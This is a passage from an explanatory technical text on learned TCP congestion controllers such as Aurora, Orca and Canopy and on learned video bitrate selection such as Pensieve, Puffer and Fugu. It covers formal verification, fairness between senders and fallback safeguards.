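Nobody controls the Internet the way a cluster scheduler controls the machines it allocates. Each sender chooses its own rate, usually without knowing who else is using the same link. A congestion-control algorithm should use the available capacity without causing long delays or heavy packet loss, and leave other senders a reasonable share. One bad decision rarely does much harm, because the algorithm makes a new decision a fraction of a second later. A long run of bad decisions is more dangerous, because it can, for example, lower the rate and never let it recover.

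### The congestion window

Congestion begins when packets reach a link faster than it can forward them. A router keeps the excess packets in a buffer, which delays them, and discards packets when the buffer is full. The congestion control algorithm runs on the sender's machine, so it cannot observe congestion directly, as *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (2022) points out. It must infer congestion from acknowledgements, the short replies that confirm a packet's arrival.

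Most algorithms control the *congestion window*, the number of unacknowledged packets a sender may have in transit. Dividing the window by the round-trip time gives the sending rate. With a window of 100 packets and a round trip of 50 milliseconds, the sender transmits 2,000 packets per second, or about 24 megabits per second for typical 1,500-byte packets.

TCP Cubic, the default algorithm in Linux, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion. It cuts the window to 70% of its size and then enlarges it along a curve:

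W(t) = 0.4 × (t − K)³ + W_max.

Here t is the number of seconds since the loss, W_max is the window just before it, and K is the time the curve takes to return to W_max. If the loss occurred at a window of 100, Cubic cuts the window to 70. The window then reaches 96 after two seconds and 100 after 4.2 seconds. It grows slowly near the size at which the last loss occurred, then speeds up if no further packet is lost, reaching about 130 after 8.4 seconds.

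Older versions of TCP use a simpler rule that explains why classic algorithms tend to share a link fairly. Each sender adds one packet to its window per round trip and halves the window after a loss. Suppose two senders have windows of 80 and 20 packets and both lose a packet. Their windows become 40 and 10, so the gap shrinks from 60 to 30. Adding a packet to each leaves the gap unchanged, and the next loss halves it again, so the windows converge. Mbrice and Liu (2026) note in their student project, *Fair-Aurora*, that such proofs assume idealised conditions. This example assumes that both senders have the same round-trip time and lose packets at the same time.

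Cubic cannot tell whether a packet was lost because of a full buffer or a poor radio signal, so it slows down in both cases. On wireless links with changing capacity, it may use only 60 to 70% of what is available.

### Aurora and Orca

Aurora lets a neural network set the sending rate directly. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it, and its developers presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2019. Aurora divides time into short intervals and calculates three numbers for each:

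- The *latency gradient* is positive if delay is rising and negative if it is falling.
- The *latency ratio* is the average delay divided by the lowest delay so far.
- The *sending ratio* is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived. It is 1 if every packet arrived and 2 if half did.

The neural network takes these numbers for the last ten intervals, 30 inputs in all, and returns one number, a, between −1 and 1. Aurora multiplies the rate by 1 + 0.025a if a is positive and divides it by 1 − 0.025a if a is negative. The rate can therefore grow by at most 2.5% per interval, so doubling it takes at least 28 intervals.

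Aurora learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss.

Losing 5% of the packets lowers the score by 100 points, which 10 extra units of throughput would offset. The formula does not account for other senders, and training included none, since *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes the training setting as one sender, one receiver and one link.

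Aurora does well in that setting. Mbrice and Liu trained a copy of it and simulated a link whose capacity switched between 20 and 40 megabits per second. The copy used 93.8% of the capacity, compared with 65.5% for Cubic.

Orca, from 2020, keeps Cubic and lets a neural network correct it. Cubic continues to adjust the window with each acknowledgement. At longer intervals, the neural network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca rescales the window:

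new window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window.

An output of 0 leaves Cubic's window unchanged. If Cubic's window is 100 packets, an output of −1 reduces it to 25 and an output of 1 raises it to 400.

Cubic is therefore only a weak safeguard. If the path can hold 100 packets in transit and another 100 in a buffer, a window of 400 could cause up to 200 packets to be dropped. Two outputs of −1 in a row would shrink a window of 100 to about 6, not counting whatever Cubic adds in between.

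The paper on Canopy, a later training method, reports two kinds of failure in Orca. First, Orca overreacted to noise. Randomly changing its delay readings by at most 5% reduced its use of the available capacity by up to 18%, although in a few cases the noise improved performance, apparently by pushing Orca out of a bad decision. Second, Orca could drop to a low sending rate and fail to recover.

### Requirements about what eventually happens

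A reachability specification can forbid a single bad decision, such as lowering the rate when recent delay was low and no packets were lost. It cannot easily express recovery, because a good controller need not speed up as soon as conditions improve. One good reading may be chance, and Aurora's ten-interval history still contains bad readings for a while after the improvement. Lin and colleagues therefore include a *temporal specification*, a requirement about a sequence of decisions. It requires the sender to eventually raise its rate after conditions change from bad to good.

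If f is the neural network and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are its successive inputs, the requirement is:

if conditions stay good, then f(xᵢ) > 0 for some i.

No finite test can refute the claim that the rate will eventually rise, since a rate that hasn't risen after a thousand decisions might rise at the next. Verifiers also need a problem of fixed size. They therefore chain k copies of the neural network and check whether the rate must rise within k decisions.

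With k = 3, the first copy receives intervals 1 to 10, the second 2 to 11 and the third 3 to 12. The verifier requires the overlapping readings to agree and all readings to count as good. It then searches for inputs that make all three outputs zero or negative. If there are none, any three consecutive decisions in good conditions include at least one increase. This holds from every starting point, so it covers runs of any length. Researchers call this kind of argument *k-induction*.

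If the search finds three decisions in a row without an increase, the result is less clear, because the rate might still rise at the fourth. The verifier can show that the rate might never rise by finding a loop, a sequence without an increase that ends in the state where it began. The neural network always gives the same output for the same input, so the sequence can continue forever if the readings repeat.

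A counterexample may be impossible in practice, because the verifier doesn't simulate the Internet. It usually allows any new reading within the stated range, including readings that no real link would produce after the controller's earlier decisions. This makes proofs safer, since they cover more than can really happen, but an engineer has to check whether a counterexample is realistic.

Verifying a chain of copies takes a lot of computation, because each copy adds units that the verifier may have to split. In the worst case, a neural network with 48 units has 2⁴⁸ combinations, and five copies have 2²⁴⁰. Lin and colleagues' chained benchmark has 151 inputs, compared with 30 for a single controller. Chaining adds no parameters, because all the copies share them.

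### What researchers proved about Aurora

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues applied this approach to Aurora in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), using whiRL, a tool built on the verifier Marabou. Marabou could not handle Aurora's smooth activation function, so the researchers replaced it with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and retrained the network. The retrained version earned similar rewards.

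Excellent conditions meant a delay within 1% of the minimum, almost no change in delay and no lost packets. Poor conditions also meant a low delay, but with at least half the packets lost. This can happen on a link with a very small buffer, where packets have little room to wait.

| Conditions | Requirement | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | The rate eventually changes | No counterexample in loops of up to 10 decisions |
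| Excellent | The rate eventually rises | Refuted with a loop of 2 decisions |
| Poor | The rate falls at the next decision | Refuted with a single decision |
| Poor | The rate eventually falls | No counterexample for up to 8 decisions; no answer within 24 hours for 9 or 10 |

The second result is the most worrying. In the counterexample, Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and then stays there, although conditions are excellent. This is realistic, because a sender that uses only a little of a link will normally find low delay and no losses, the same readings that should make it speed up. Orca's failure to recover, found by testing, was a similar fault.

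Eliyahu and colleagues checked the neural network after each of seven rounds of training and found that more training did not help. For the first and last requirements in the table, the network passed the same checks from the first round on, but it failed the other two requirements throughout. The researchers suggest that the reward function penalizes some kinds of bad behaviour heavily, so training removes those early and leaves others. They also caution against attributing these faults to the original Aurora, since they tested a retrained variant.

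Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used k-induction to settle the two open cases. Both requirements hold for runs of any length. The proof for excellent conditions used two copies of the neural network and took seconds, while the one for poor conditions used five copies and about 4.5 hours. (Their text describes the first result as a proof that the rate eventually rises. That conflicts with the earlier counterexample, and the case left open was that the rate eventually changes.)

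The proof for poor conditions shows only that the rate falls at least once in any five consecutive decisions. Aurora could lower its rate by 0.1%, raise it by 2.5% four times and still satisfy the requirement while losing half its packets. A stronger specification would compare the rate after five decisions with the rate before them. The same chain of copies could support this, although multiplying successive rate changes would be harder for most verifiers to handle.

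Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they reached about the same reward. Under heavy loss, some copies failed to slow down, but only when the highest sending ratio in their recent history was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended on how high the ratios were. Controllers that perform equally well in training can therefore behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, and a proof about one copy doesn't apply to a retrained one.

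### Wider ranges of conditions

The 2021 specifications cover narrow ranges, such as a latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) tried to cover most of Aurora's possible inputs. They compared two copies of the neural network on slightly different inputs, much as Lin and colleagues do for row-count estimates. A small change in any input should not turn a clear increase in the rate into a clear decrease, or the reverse. More arriving packets or a shorter delay should not make the rate clearly fall when it would otherwise have risen.

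The tested version of Aurora uses three past intervals instead of ten, so it has nine inputs. With each input limited to 70% of its range, three verification tools proved all three properties. With the full ranges, one tool found counterexamples to all three, and the other two, Marabou and αβ-CROWN, reached no answer within the ten-minute limit.

The proofs cover 70% of the range of each of the nine inputs, so they cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of all input combinations by volume. As with the map of crime locations, they could cover a much higher or lower share of real cases.

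Some counterexamples also matter more than others. Zangooei and colleagues count a reversal only if the neural network's average output moves from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, or the other way round. At Aurora's usual step size, the smallest such reversal turns an increase of about 0.6% in the sending rate into a decrease of about 0.6%. A single reversal of this size would be harmless, but a controller that reversed repeatedly could hold its rate far from where it should be. The properties cover only single decisions, so they cannot distinguish an isolated reversal from repeated ones.

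### Training with a verifier in the loop

All these methods check a finished neural network and return a yes, a no or no answer. Canopy, which its developers first called C3, instead uses a verifier during training, so that each check gives the neural network something to learn from. They applied it to Orca with two kinds of rule:

- *Performance.* If recent queueing delays were all in the top quarter of the scale, the window must not grow. If they were all in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink.
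- *Robustness.* Changing the delay readings by up to 5% must not change the window by more than 1%.

At each training step, Canopy does the following:

1. It takes the controller's current inputs and replaces the delay readings with a range, such as everything from 0.75 to 1. The other inputs keep their observed values.
2. It cuts this range into five slices.
3. It pushes each slice through the neural network by *interval propagation*. For every unit, it calculates the lowest and highest value that the unit could have, given the ranges from the layer before.
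4. It converts the resulting range of outputs into a range of possible windows, using Cubic's current window and Orca's formula.
5. It measures how close this range comes to satisfying the rule. The score is 1 if the whole range is allowed, 0 if none of it is, and otherwise the share that is allowed.
6. It averages the scores and mixes them into the reward.

A tiny neural network can illustrate the calculation. Let d be the delay, let r(z) turn negative numbers into zero, and let the output be

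a = r(d − 0.5) − r(d − 0.4).

Suppose the previous window and Cubic's current window are both 100, and the window must not grow when d is between 0.8 and 1. The first term lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval propagation treats the two terms as independent, so it bounds a between 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Orca's formula turns this into a window between 66 and 115, a change of −34 to +15. About 70% of that range is allowed, so the score is 0.7.

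In fact, the neural network always satisfies the rule. Both terms rise together, so a is always −0.1 and the window always shrinks to 87. Splitting the delay range in half shows that the rule holds. For delays from 0.8 to 0.9, one term lies between 0.3 and 0.4 and the other between 0.4 and 0.5, so a lies between −0.2 and 0. The upper half gives the same range for a. The window cannot grow in either half, so both score 1.

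The final reward is

(1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × verifier's score,

where λ sets the weight of the rule. Canopy's developers chose 0.25. If the ordinary reward is 0.8, raising the verifier's score from 0.7 to 1 raises the total from 0.775 to 0.85. A plain yes or no would give the neural network no credit for getting closer to the rule, which makes it hard to learn from.

### How much Canopy's certificates cover

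The detailed results come from the version published as C3. Its developers ran it on 22 emulated links, 18 with artificial changes in capacity and four based on recordings of real networks. Each time C3 made a decision, they divided the delay range into 50 slices and counted how many they could prove safe. They call such a proof a certificate.

| Rule | Slices proved, Canopy | Slices proved, Orca | Decisions with all 50 slices proved, Canopy |
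|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: window must not grow | 54–69% | 24–44% | 50–66% |
| Low delay: window must not shrink | 67–75% | 14–43% | 62–71% |

For the robustness rule, Canopy proved all 50 slices in 44 to 70% of decisions, while Orca managed it in fewer than 5%.

This is a large improvement, but it leaves between a quarter and a half of the delay range without a certificate. Some of those slices may be safe, since interval propagation can be too conservative, as in the example. Each certificate varies only the delay and holds the other inputs at their values at that moment, so the percentages don't cover other combinations of throughput and loss. Canopy also doesn't support requirements about sequences of decisions, so it cannot prove that a sender recovers from a low rate.

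With small buffers, Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 7 to 38% lower than Orca's, and it lost 18 to 30% fewer packets. With large buffers, its 95th-percentile delay was 29 to 78% lower. When the delay readings contained up to 5% noise, Canopy's use of capacity fell by at most 2%, compared with 18% for Orca.

On the recordings of real networks with large buffers, Canopy had shorter delays than Orca but used 7.5% less of the capacity, because it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. Raising λ, the weight given to the rule, from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced delays by another 42% and use of capacity by another 10.1%. Training also ran at about a fifth of the normal speed.

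The developers recorded that during Orca's ordinary training, its score on the rules fell as its reward rose. Orca had learned to increase its reward by breaking the rules more often. For this controller, at least, better average performance came with worse worst-case behaviour, so an operator could not rely on further training to make it safer. An operator could, however, use certificates as a guardrail by calculating them while the controller runs and letting Cubic set the congestion window whenever one fails.

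### Fairness to other senders

None of these specifications covers fairness, and a specification for one neural network cannot express it, because fairness depends on the rates of all the senders over time, including those that use other algorithms. Aurora's inputs describe only its own packets, which can have low delay and no losses whether two senders share a link equally or one of them has 90% of it.

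The usual measure is *Jain's index*. For N senders with throughputs x₁ to x_N, it is

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (N × Σ xᵢ²).

J is 1 when all N senders get equal shares and 1/N when one sender takes everything. A value near 1 can still mean unequal shares. With two senders, J is 0.9 if one gets twice as much as the other, and 0.61 if one gets nine times as much.

Aurora's developers themselves asked whether they could train it to "play well" with other algorithms. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attempt to stop Aurora becoming a "bandwidth hog" by adding rules against continuously raising its sending rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) reports that two Aurora senders never settled on stable rates in a simulated data centre. That may be partly because Aurora was designed for the Internet.

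Mbrice and Liu measured what happens when Aurora shares a simulated link with Cubic. They tried three changes, each of which required retraining.

| Change to Aurora | Aurora's throughput relative to Cubic's | Cubic's loss of throughput compared with having the link to itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 times | 24% |
| Penalty for exceeding an estimated fair share | 13.0 times | 33% |
| Two extra inputs about competing senders | 11.4 times | 28% |
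| Four times the penalty for lost packets | 5.2 times | 12% |

The ratio of 9.5 exaggerates Aurora's effect on Cubic. If Cubic lost only 24% of its throughput on average, it must have performed poorly on these links even when running alone, probably because it slowed down after every random loss. Much of the gap is therefore capacity that Cubic would not have used. Even so, that loss is a real harm to senders who did not choose Aurora.

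The penalty for exceeding a fair share was meant to make Aurora fairer, but it made Aurora less fair to Cubic. Mbrice and Liu had tuned it against another Aurora sender, and the tuning did not carry over. Even against Aurora, the strongest version of the penalty produced an unfair split, with 3.1 megabits per second for the modified sender and 0.4 for the ordinary one. They suspect that the modified sender learned to speed up before the second sender arrived and then did not give way. The heavier penalty for lost packets worked best against Cubic because it makes Aurora back off after losses, as Cubic does. Against an ordinary Aurora sender, however, the sender with this penalty got the smaller share, 1.3 megabits per second to the other's 2.2.

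These results come from a simple simulator, and the students trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. The students also failed to reproduce the severe unfairness between Aurora senders that an earlier study reported. Two ordinary Auroras had an average index of 0.90, higher than any modified version achieved against an ordinary one. In the worst run the index was 0.67, meaning one sender had more than five times the throughput of the other.

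A verifier could in principle check fairness by combining copies of all the senders' controllers with a model of the link. Checking two Aurora senders over ten decisions would take 20 copies, plus equations for the queue they share. Ten decisions would reveal little about fairness, since Aurora can change its rate by at most 28% in that time. If the other sender uses Cubic, the model must also include Cubic's rules. Hand-written algorithms can be unfair to one another too, so it might be more realistic to limit the harm to an existing sender than to require equal shares.

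### Checking decisions at the link

Another approach is to enforce shares of a link's capacity at the link itself. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, place a checking program between a controller and the link's queues. The controller, which can be a neural network, a hand-written rule or a language model, proposes at short, regular intervals how much capacity each class of traffic should get. The program carries out the proposal if it satisfies the operator's rules and otherwise changes it to the nearest one that does.

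Suppose a link can send 100 packets per interval and the operator guarantees the second of two traffic classes at least 20. If a neural network proposes 95 for the first class and 5 for the second, the program can change this to 80 and 20. It can also limit queues. If 150 packets are waiting, up to 90 more may arrive and the limit is 200, at least 150 + 90 − 200 = 40 must leave the queue. The program can send them on or, if the rules allow, discard some.

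The guarantee applies to what the link does, so nobody has to verify the neural network. But it holds only if the operator knows the most traffic that can arrive and an upper limit on the current queue, and if the link's scheduler delivers a known share of the service the program requests. If that share is 80%, the program has to request 50 packets of service to be sure of 40. When no action can satisfy all the rules, for example during an overload, there is no firm guarantee. The program then reports the problem and uses a fallback that keeps the violation small.

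Bilal and colleagues proved that their method works under these conditions and tested it in a simulated network, but left tests on Linux or real hardware for later. Their method also solves a somewhat different problem from Aurora's. An operator can protect one class of traffic from another on links it controls, but the sender of a video usually controls none of the links to the viewer. Within a class, an aggressive sender could still crowd out the others unless the operator gave each sender its own queue.

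### Proofs and deployment

ByteDance's trial on Douyin is still the strongest evidence from live use, but the existing proofs have little bearing on it because its language model was much larger than the controllers researchers have verified. The proofs about Aurora cover small retrained copies of it, and Canopy's certificates come from emulated links. Nobody appears to have published a live trial of a congestion controller that has either a proof that it recovers from a low rate or a tested limit on the harm it does to other senders.

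## Video bitrate selection

A video player chooses how much data to request, whereas a congestion controller sets how fast data is sent. A bad choice by the player blurs the picture or stops playback, but loses no data. The requirements a neural network must meet are therefore less obvious here than for an index or a Bloom filter.

### How a player chooses

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but a larger file. The player picks a bitrate before each download and keeps unplayed chunks in a buffer. Playback drains the buffer steadily, and each finished download adds to it. If the buffer runs out, playback stalls.

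Suppose chunks last 4 seconds, the connection carries 2 megabits per second and the buffer holds 10 seconds of video. A chunk at 4 megabits per second contains 16 megabits and takes 8 seconds to download, so the buffer falls to 2 seconds, then rises to 6 when the chunk is added. If the player picks the same quality again, the buffer runs out during the download and the viewer waits 2 seconds. At 1 megabit per second, each chunk would download in 2 seconds and the buffer would grow, but the picture would be worse than the connection allows.

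Viewers also dislike quality that keeps changing. A common score combines all three concerns:

score = Σ Rₙ − μ × Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|,

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, Tₙ is the time playback stalls while the player waits for it, and μ is the weight given to stalls. With μ = 4, three chunks at 2 megabits per second score 6. Chunks at 1, 4 and 4 with a one-second stall have a higher average bitrate but score only 9 − 4 − 3 = 2.

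The simplest good rule uses only the buffer. It picks a low quality when the buffer is nearly empty and raises the quality as the buffer fills. MPC, the rule that beat a learned policy in one of the simulations described earlier, predicts the connection's speed from the last five downloads and plans the quality of the next several chunks to maximise the score.

### Pensieve and its simulator

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, replaced such rules with a neural network. Its inputs include the buffer length, recent download speeds and times, the last bitrate chosen, the size of the next chunk in each version and the number of chunks left. It outputs a probability for each available bitrate.

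Pensieve learns by reinforcement learning, with a score like the one above as its reward. Training on real downloads would be slow because the program would have to wait for every chunk, so Mao and colleagues wrote a simulator. For each chunk, it uses the speed in a recording of a real or artificial network to calculate how long the chunk would take to download. It then subtracts that time from the buffer, records any stall and adds the new chunk. The simulator can simulate 100 hours of downloads in 10 minutes.

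Pensieve learned some behaviour that hand-written rules lacked. On an artificial connection whose speed varied widely around an average of about 4.5 megabits per second, a cautious version of MPC estimated the speed at only about 2 megabits per second and stayed at lower bitrates even as its buffer grew. Pensieve built up a buffer and then switched to the highest bitrate. Mao and colleagues reported that its average scores were 12 to 25% above those of the best existing method across their tests, most of which used recorded network conditions, and that it did well on networks unlike those in its training.

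### The Puffer trial

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested Pensieve on real viewers in *Learning in situ*. They built Puffer, a free website at Stanford University that streams six television channels. Puffer randomly assigned each visit to an algorithm, and viewers did not know which one. Between January 2019 and February 2020, it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The main comparison covers eight months of that period and 13.1 years of video.

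| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality | Change in quality between chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu, partly learned | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| Buffer-based rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| Cautious MPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

Pensieve's picture quality, measured by how closely the compressed picture resembles the original, was worse than that of the buffer-based rule. With Pensieve, video stalled for about 6 seconds per hour instead of 7, but the margins of error on stall times were between 13 and 21%, so that difference may be due to chance.

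Stalls are hard to measure because they are rare. Only 4% of the streams had any. Connections slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for 83% of the stalled time but only 14% of viewing. Yan and colleagues calculated that even a year of video per algorithm would not reliably reveal a 20% difference in stalling. Earlier studies had claimed gains of about 3 to 25% based on recordings or on live tests lasting hours or days.

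The trial was not entirely fair to Pensieve. Pensieve maximises bitrate, whereas the other four algorithms used the picture-quality measure on which the researchers judged them. Pensieve came second on bitrate. The researchers had also designed Fugu, although random assignment and public data limit how much that could bias the result.

This approach did better in a larger live test, in which Pensieve's developers tried a similar policy on more than 30 million video streams at Facebook. In a draft of the Puffer paper, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) report that the policy raised bitrate by 1.6% over Facebook's existing rule. Any change in stalling was within statistical noise. Learned policies can therefore beat a hand-written rule in live use, but by much less than the simulations suggested.

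### Why the simulations were too optimistic

One possible cause is that Pensieve was trained on network conditions that differed from those of Puffer's viewers. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained a new copy on network speeds recorded from Puffer's streams and ran it for a month in early 2020. The new copy did better than the original but still significantly worse than the buffer-based rule.

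The way simulators replay recorded speeds may explain some of the rest. In a replay, a file twice as large takes twice as long to download. On a real connection, congestion control may still be raising the sending rate when a small file finishes, and a large file takes long enough for the link's capacity to change. Downloads also depend on other traffic and changing delays, which a list of speeds leaves out.

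Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to simulator errors because it needs an environment that responds to each choice. Training on live viewers would avoid the simulator, but stalls vary so randomly that learning would be very slow. It would also mean experimenting on real viewing sessions, as Bao's training does on database queries.

### Fugu

Fugu avoids the problem by using its neural network only to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. A version of MPC then chooses the bitrate, using the predictions to plan the next five chunks. The actual time is known as soon as the chunk arrives, so Fugu can train the network with supervised learning on data from the live service.

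The network has two layers of 64 units. Its inputs are the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, the size of the proposed chunk, and congestion-control data such as the current window. It outputs probabilities for 21 ranges of download time. A single predicted time would not show the risk of a stall. If a chunk has a 90% chance of arriving in 1 second and a 10% chance of taking 10 seconds, the most likely time is 1 second, but a player with 5 seconds of buffered video would stall one time in ten. When Yan and colleagues gave the planner only the most likely range, the share of time stalled was five times as high.

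Fugu was the only algorithm in the trial to beat the buffer-based rule on both stalls and picture quality. The cautious version of MPC stalled about as little as Fugu but had the worst picture quality of the five algorithms.

The researchers also trained a copy of Fugu in an emulator, which runs the real streaming software over an artificially limited connection. This copy did far worse with live viewers than every other algorithm. Because it had the same design as the successful version, its failure is the clearest evidence in the trial that training data from outside the service can make a learned component perform badly.

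### Results since 2020

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day, expecting the Internet to change, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) reports almost 900 days of this comparison. On average, daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and cut stall time by about 4% compared with a copy not retrained since February 2019. In some months the retrained version stalled half as much as the old one, and in others twice as much.

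Memento's developers suspected that the training data contained too many ordinary streams, because Puffer selected a million examples at random. Memento groups similar examples and discards mostly from crowded groups, which leaves more room for examples of rare conditions. It retrains only when the stored examples cover enough new conditions. In a live test on Puffer from October 2022 to July 2023, Memento retrained seven times and stalled 14% less than the 2019 copy, with almost the same picture quality. Puffer discontinued the version retrained daily 17 days into the test, so Memento could not be compared directly with it for most of that period.

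How Memento chooses its training examples is probably more useful to developers of learned components than the size of its gain. Random sampling reproduces the usual mix of traffic, so a model can train on millions of examples and still learn little about the slowest connections, where most stalls happen. But a version of Memento that always kept the rarest examples also accumulated noise, and its picture quality fell by 4.4%.

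More recent tests of learned bitrate policies, such as the *ReForge* comparison described earlier, have mostly gone back to simulations and recordings.

### Handing control to a simple rule

If a policy does well on familiar networks and badly on others, a player could use it only while conditions look familiar. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added such a switch to Pensieve, with the buffer-based rule as the fallback. They compared three warning signs:

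- *Unfamiliar speeds.* A program learns a boundary around the speeds in the training data, using their recent averages and how much they vary. It hands over control when three decisions in a row fall outside the boundary.
- *Disagreement about the choice.* Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting parameters, each propose a bitrate. The program drops the two most unusual answers and measures how much the other three differ.
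- *Disagreement about the future.* Five networks predict the total reward that Pensieve will earn from now on. The program compares their predictions in the same way.

For both kinds of disagreement, the program hands over control if the measure fluctuates too much for several decisions in a row.

Rotman and colleagues trained Pensieve on each of six sets of network speeds and tested it on all six. Two sets were recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four were artificial. Plain Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule in all 6 cases where the training and test sets were the same. In the other 30 it usually lost to the rule, and sometimes it did worse than picking bitrates at random.

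To compare the warning signs fairly, the researchers set the thresholds so that all three versions did equally well in familiar conditions. In those conditions, the versions scored higher than the buffer-based rule but lower than plain Pensieve, because each sometimes switched to the rule unnecessarily. In unfamiliar conditions, all three had a better average, median and worst score than plain Pensieve.

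Checking for unfamiliar speeds gave the best average performance and the best worst case. It also needed the least computation, with less than 8 seconds of training and about half a millisecond per decision. Using predictions of future reward allowed higher gains in the best cases, since Pensieve could stay in control when it performed well on an unfamiliar network. Checking for disagreement about the bitrate worked worst, with a lower average than random choices. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies of Pensieve had learned different but equally good policies. The copies would then disagree even on familiar networks, so the threshold had to be too tolerant.

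These results come from emulated networks, and the researchers call them preliminary. The switch also takes time. With 4-second chunks, three decisions cover 12 seconds of video, long enough for bad choices to empty a short buffer. The switch is worth having only if the learned policy is better in ordinary use. On Puffer, the buffer-based rule gave a better picture and stalled about as little, so an operator could have used that rule all the time.

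### Three requirements and what verification found

A proof could rule out some bad choices before anyone watches a video. Lin and colleagues set three requirements for bitrate networks:

1. In good download conditions, the network must not pick the lowest quality.
2. In bad conditions, it must not pick the highest.
3. When conditions improve, it must not pick a lower quality.

The requirements for good and bad conditions are reachability specifications. The requirement for improving conditions is a monotonicity specification, which a verifier can check with two copies of the network, as it does for row-count estimates. The bitrate networks in the benchmark have 48 inputs and between 103,000 and 527,000 parameters. The smallest is about 25 times the size of the benchmark's largest congestion controller.

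Eliyahu and colleagues had already checked Pensieve with whiRL, the tool they used on Aurora. Across the systems they examined, they proved that some basic requirements hold and found specific scenarios that violate others. Lin and colleagues list one such fault for video, in which a learned streaming system may pick the worst bitrate even when network conditions are good. A counterexample proves that the fault is possible, but it doesn't show how often viewers would encounter it. Puffer's averages measure what viewers usually get, so they could hide a rare bad choice.

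Eliyahu and colleagues suggest using counterexamples as extra training data, as a sign that the network needs more training, or to find conditions in which other code should overrule it. Overruling is easy here because a few lines of code could forbid the highest bitrate whenever the chunk would probably take longer to download than the buffer lasts. The requirement for bad conditions would then hold to the extent that the estimate of download time is right, whatever the network's parameters are.

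Good conditions are harder to define. At the start of a video, the lowest quality can be sensible even on a fast connection, because the buffer is empty and the viewer wants playback to begin. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, where the reward strongly favoured high definition, Pensieve downloaded chunks at the lowest bitrate to build up its buffer, then switched to high definition and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. A specification that ignored the buffer could forbid this behaviour.

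Monotonicity can also forbid a reasonable choice. For example, the last three speeds might be 2, 3 and 4 megabits per second on one connection and 6, 5 and 4 on another. Every reading on the second connection is at least as high, so the rule requires at least the same quality there. But the second connection's speed is falling, and a player that predicts the trend will continue would sensibly choose a lower quality than on the first.

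### Which requirements must hold

By the standard used earlier, bitrate selection is not a critical component, because a player can continue without the neural network's output. All versions of a chunk show the same scene, so a wrong choice cannot corrupt anything. The damage is mainly lost revenue when viewers dissatisfied with the quality leave.

Some requirements are still strict, but they concern the player's basic operation and not the quality of its choices.

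| Requirement | Effect of breaking it once | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen version exists | The player has nothing to download | Offer the network only versions on the list |
| A choice arrives in time | Playback may stop | Use a low quality after a time limit |
| Not the highest quality in bad conditions | Possibly a stall | Overrule the network, and measure stalls |
| Not the lowest quality in good conditions | A few seconds of blur | Limit how often it happens |
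| No lower quality when conditions improve | Often nothing a viewer would notice | Use violations to look for faults in training |

The requirements in the first two rows must always hold, and ordinary code can enforce them. Lin and colleagues call the other three "better-to-obey". They say that their specifications reflect their own understanding of each application and that designing good ones is an open problem.

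A bitrate network and a database index need different evidence. Dietmüller and colleagues estimate that YouTube serves about 30 billion video chunks a day. A bitrate network that chose poorly for one chunk in 100,000 would make 300,000 chunks a day look worse than necessary, each for a few seconds. Few viewers would notice, and a live trial could show whether the service had improved overall. A database index that failed to find one record in 100,000 would be unacceptable however fast it was.

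One blurred chunk hardly matters, but a player on a fast connection should not stay at the lowest quality for a whole film. Eliyahu and colleagues consider a limit on how long bad behaviour can last to be a natural requirement for many learned systems. For video, a developer could require the player to leave the lowest quality within five chunks once the buffer is full and the connection is fast. A verifier could check this with five copies of the network, one per chunk, or the player could count the chunks and switch to the buffer-based rule after the fifth.

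## How the requirements differ from image classification and aircraft control

Learned components have no single safety requirement in common, since a missing database record and a blurred video chunk require different evidence. Lin and colleagues argue that these components, as a group, still differ from the image classifiers and aircraft controllers on which researchers developed most verification tools. The table compares the six components with those two baselines.

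| System | Wrong answer | Inputs to cover | Is the right answer known? | How time enters | Who can influence the inputs | Time for one decision | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index and Bloom filter | A stored key goes missing | Every possible key | Yes | New keys make the model outdated | Anyone who can add keys | A few microseconds at most | Wider search, B-tree or backup filter |
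| Row-count estimator | An estimate that causes a slow plan | Every query | Yes, after running the query | New rows make the model outdated | Anyone who adds rows or writes queries | A few milliseconds at most | Old estimator |
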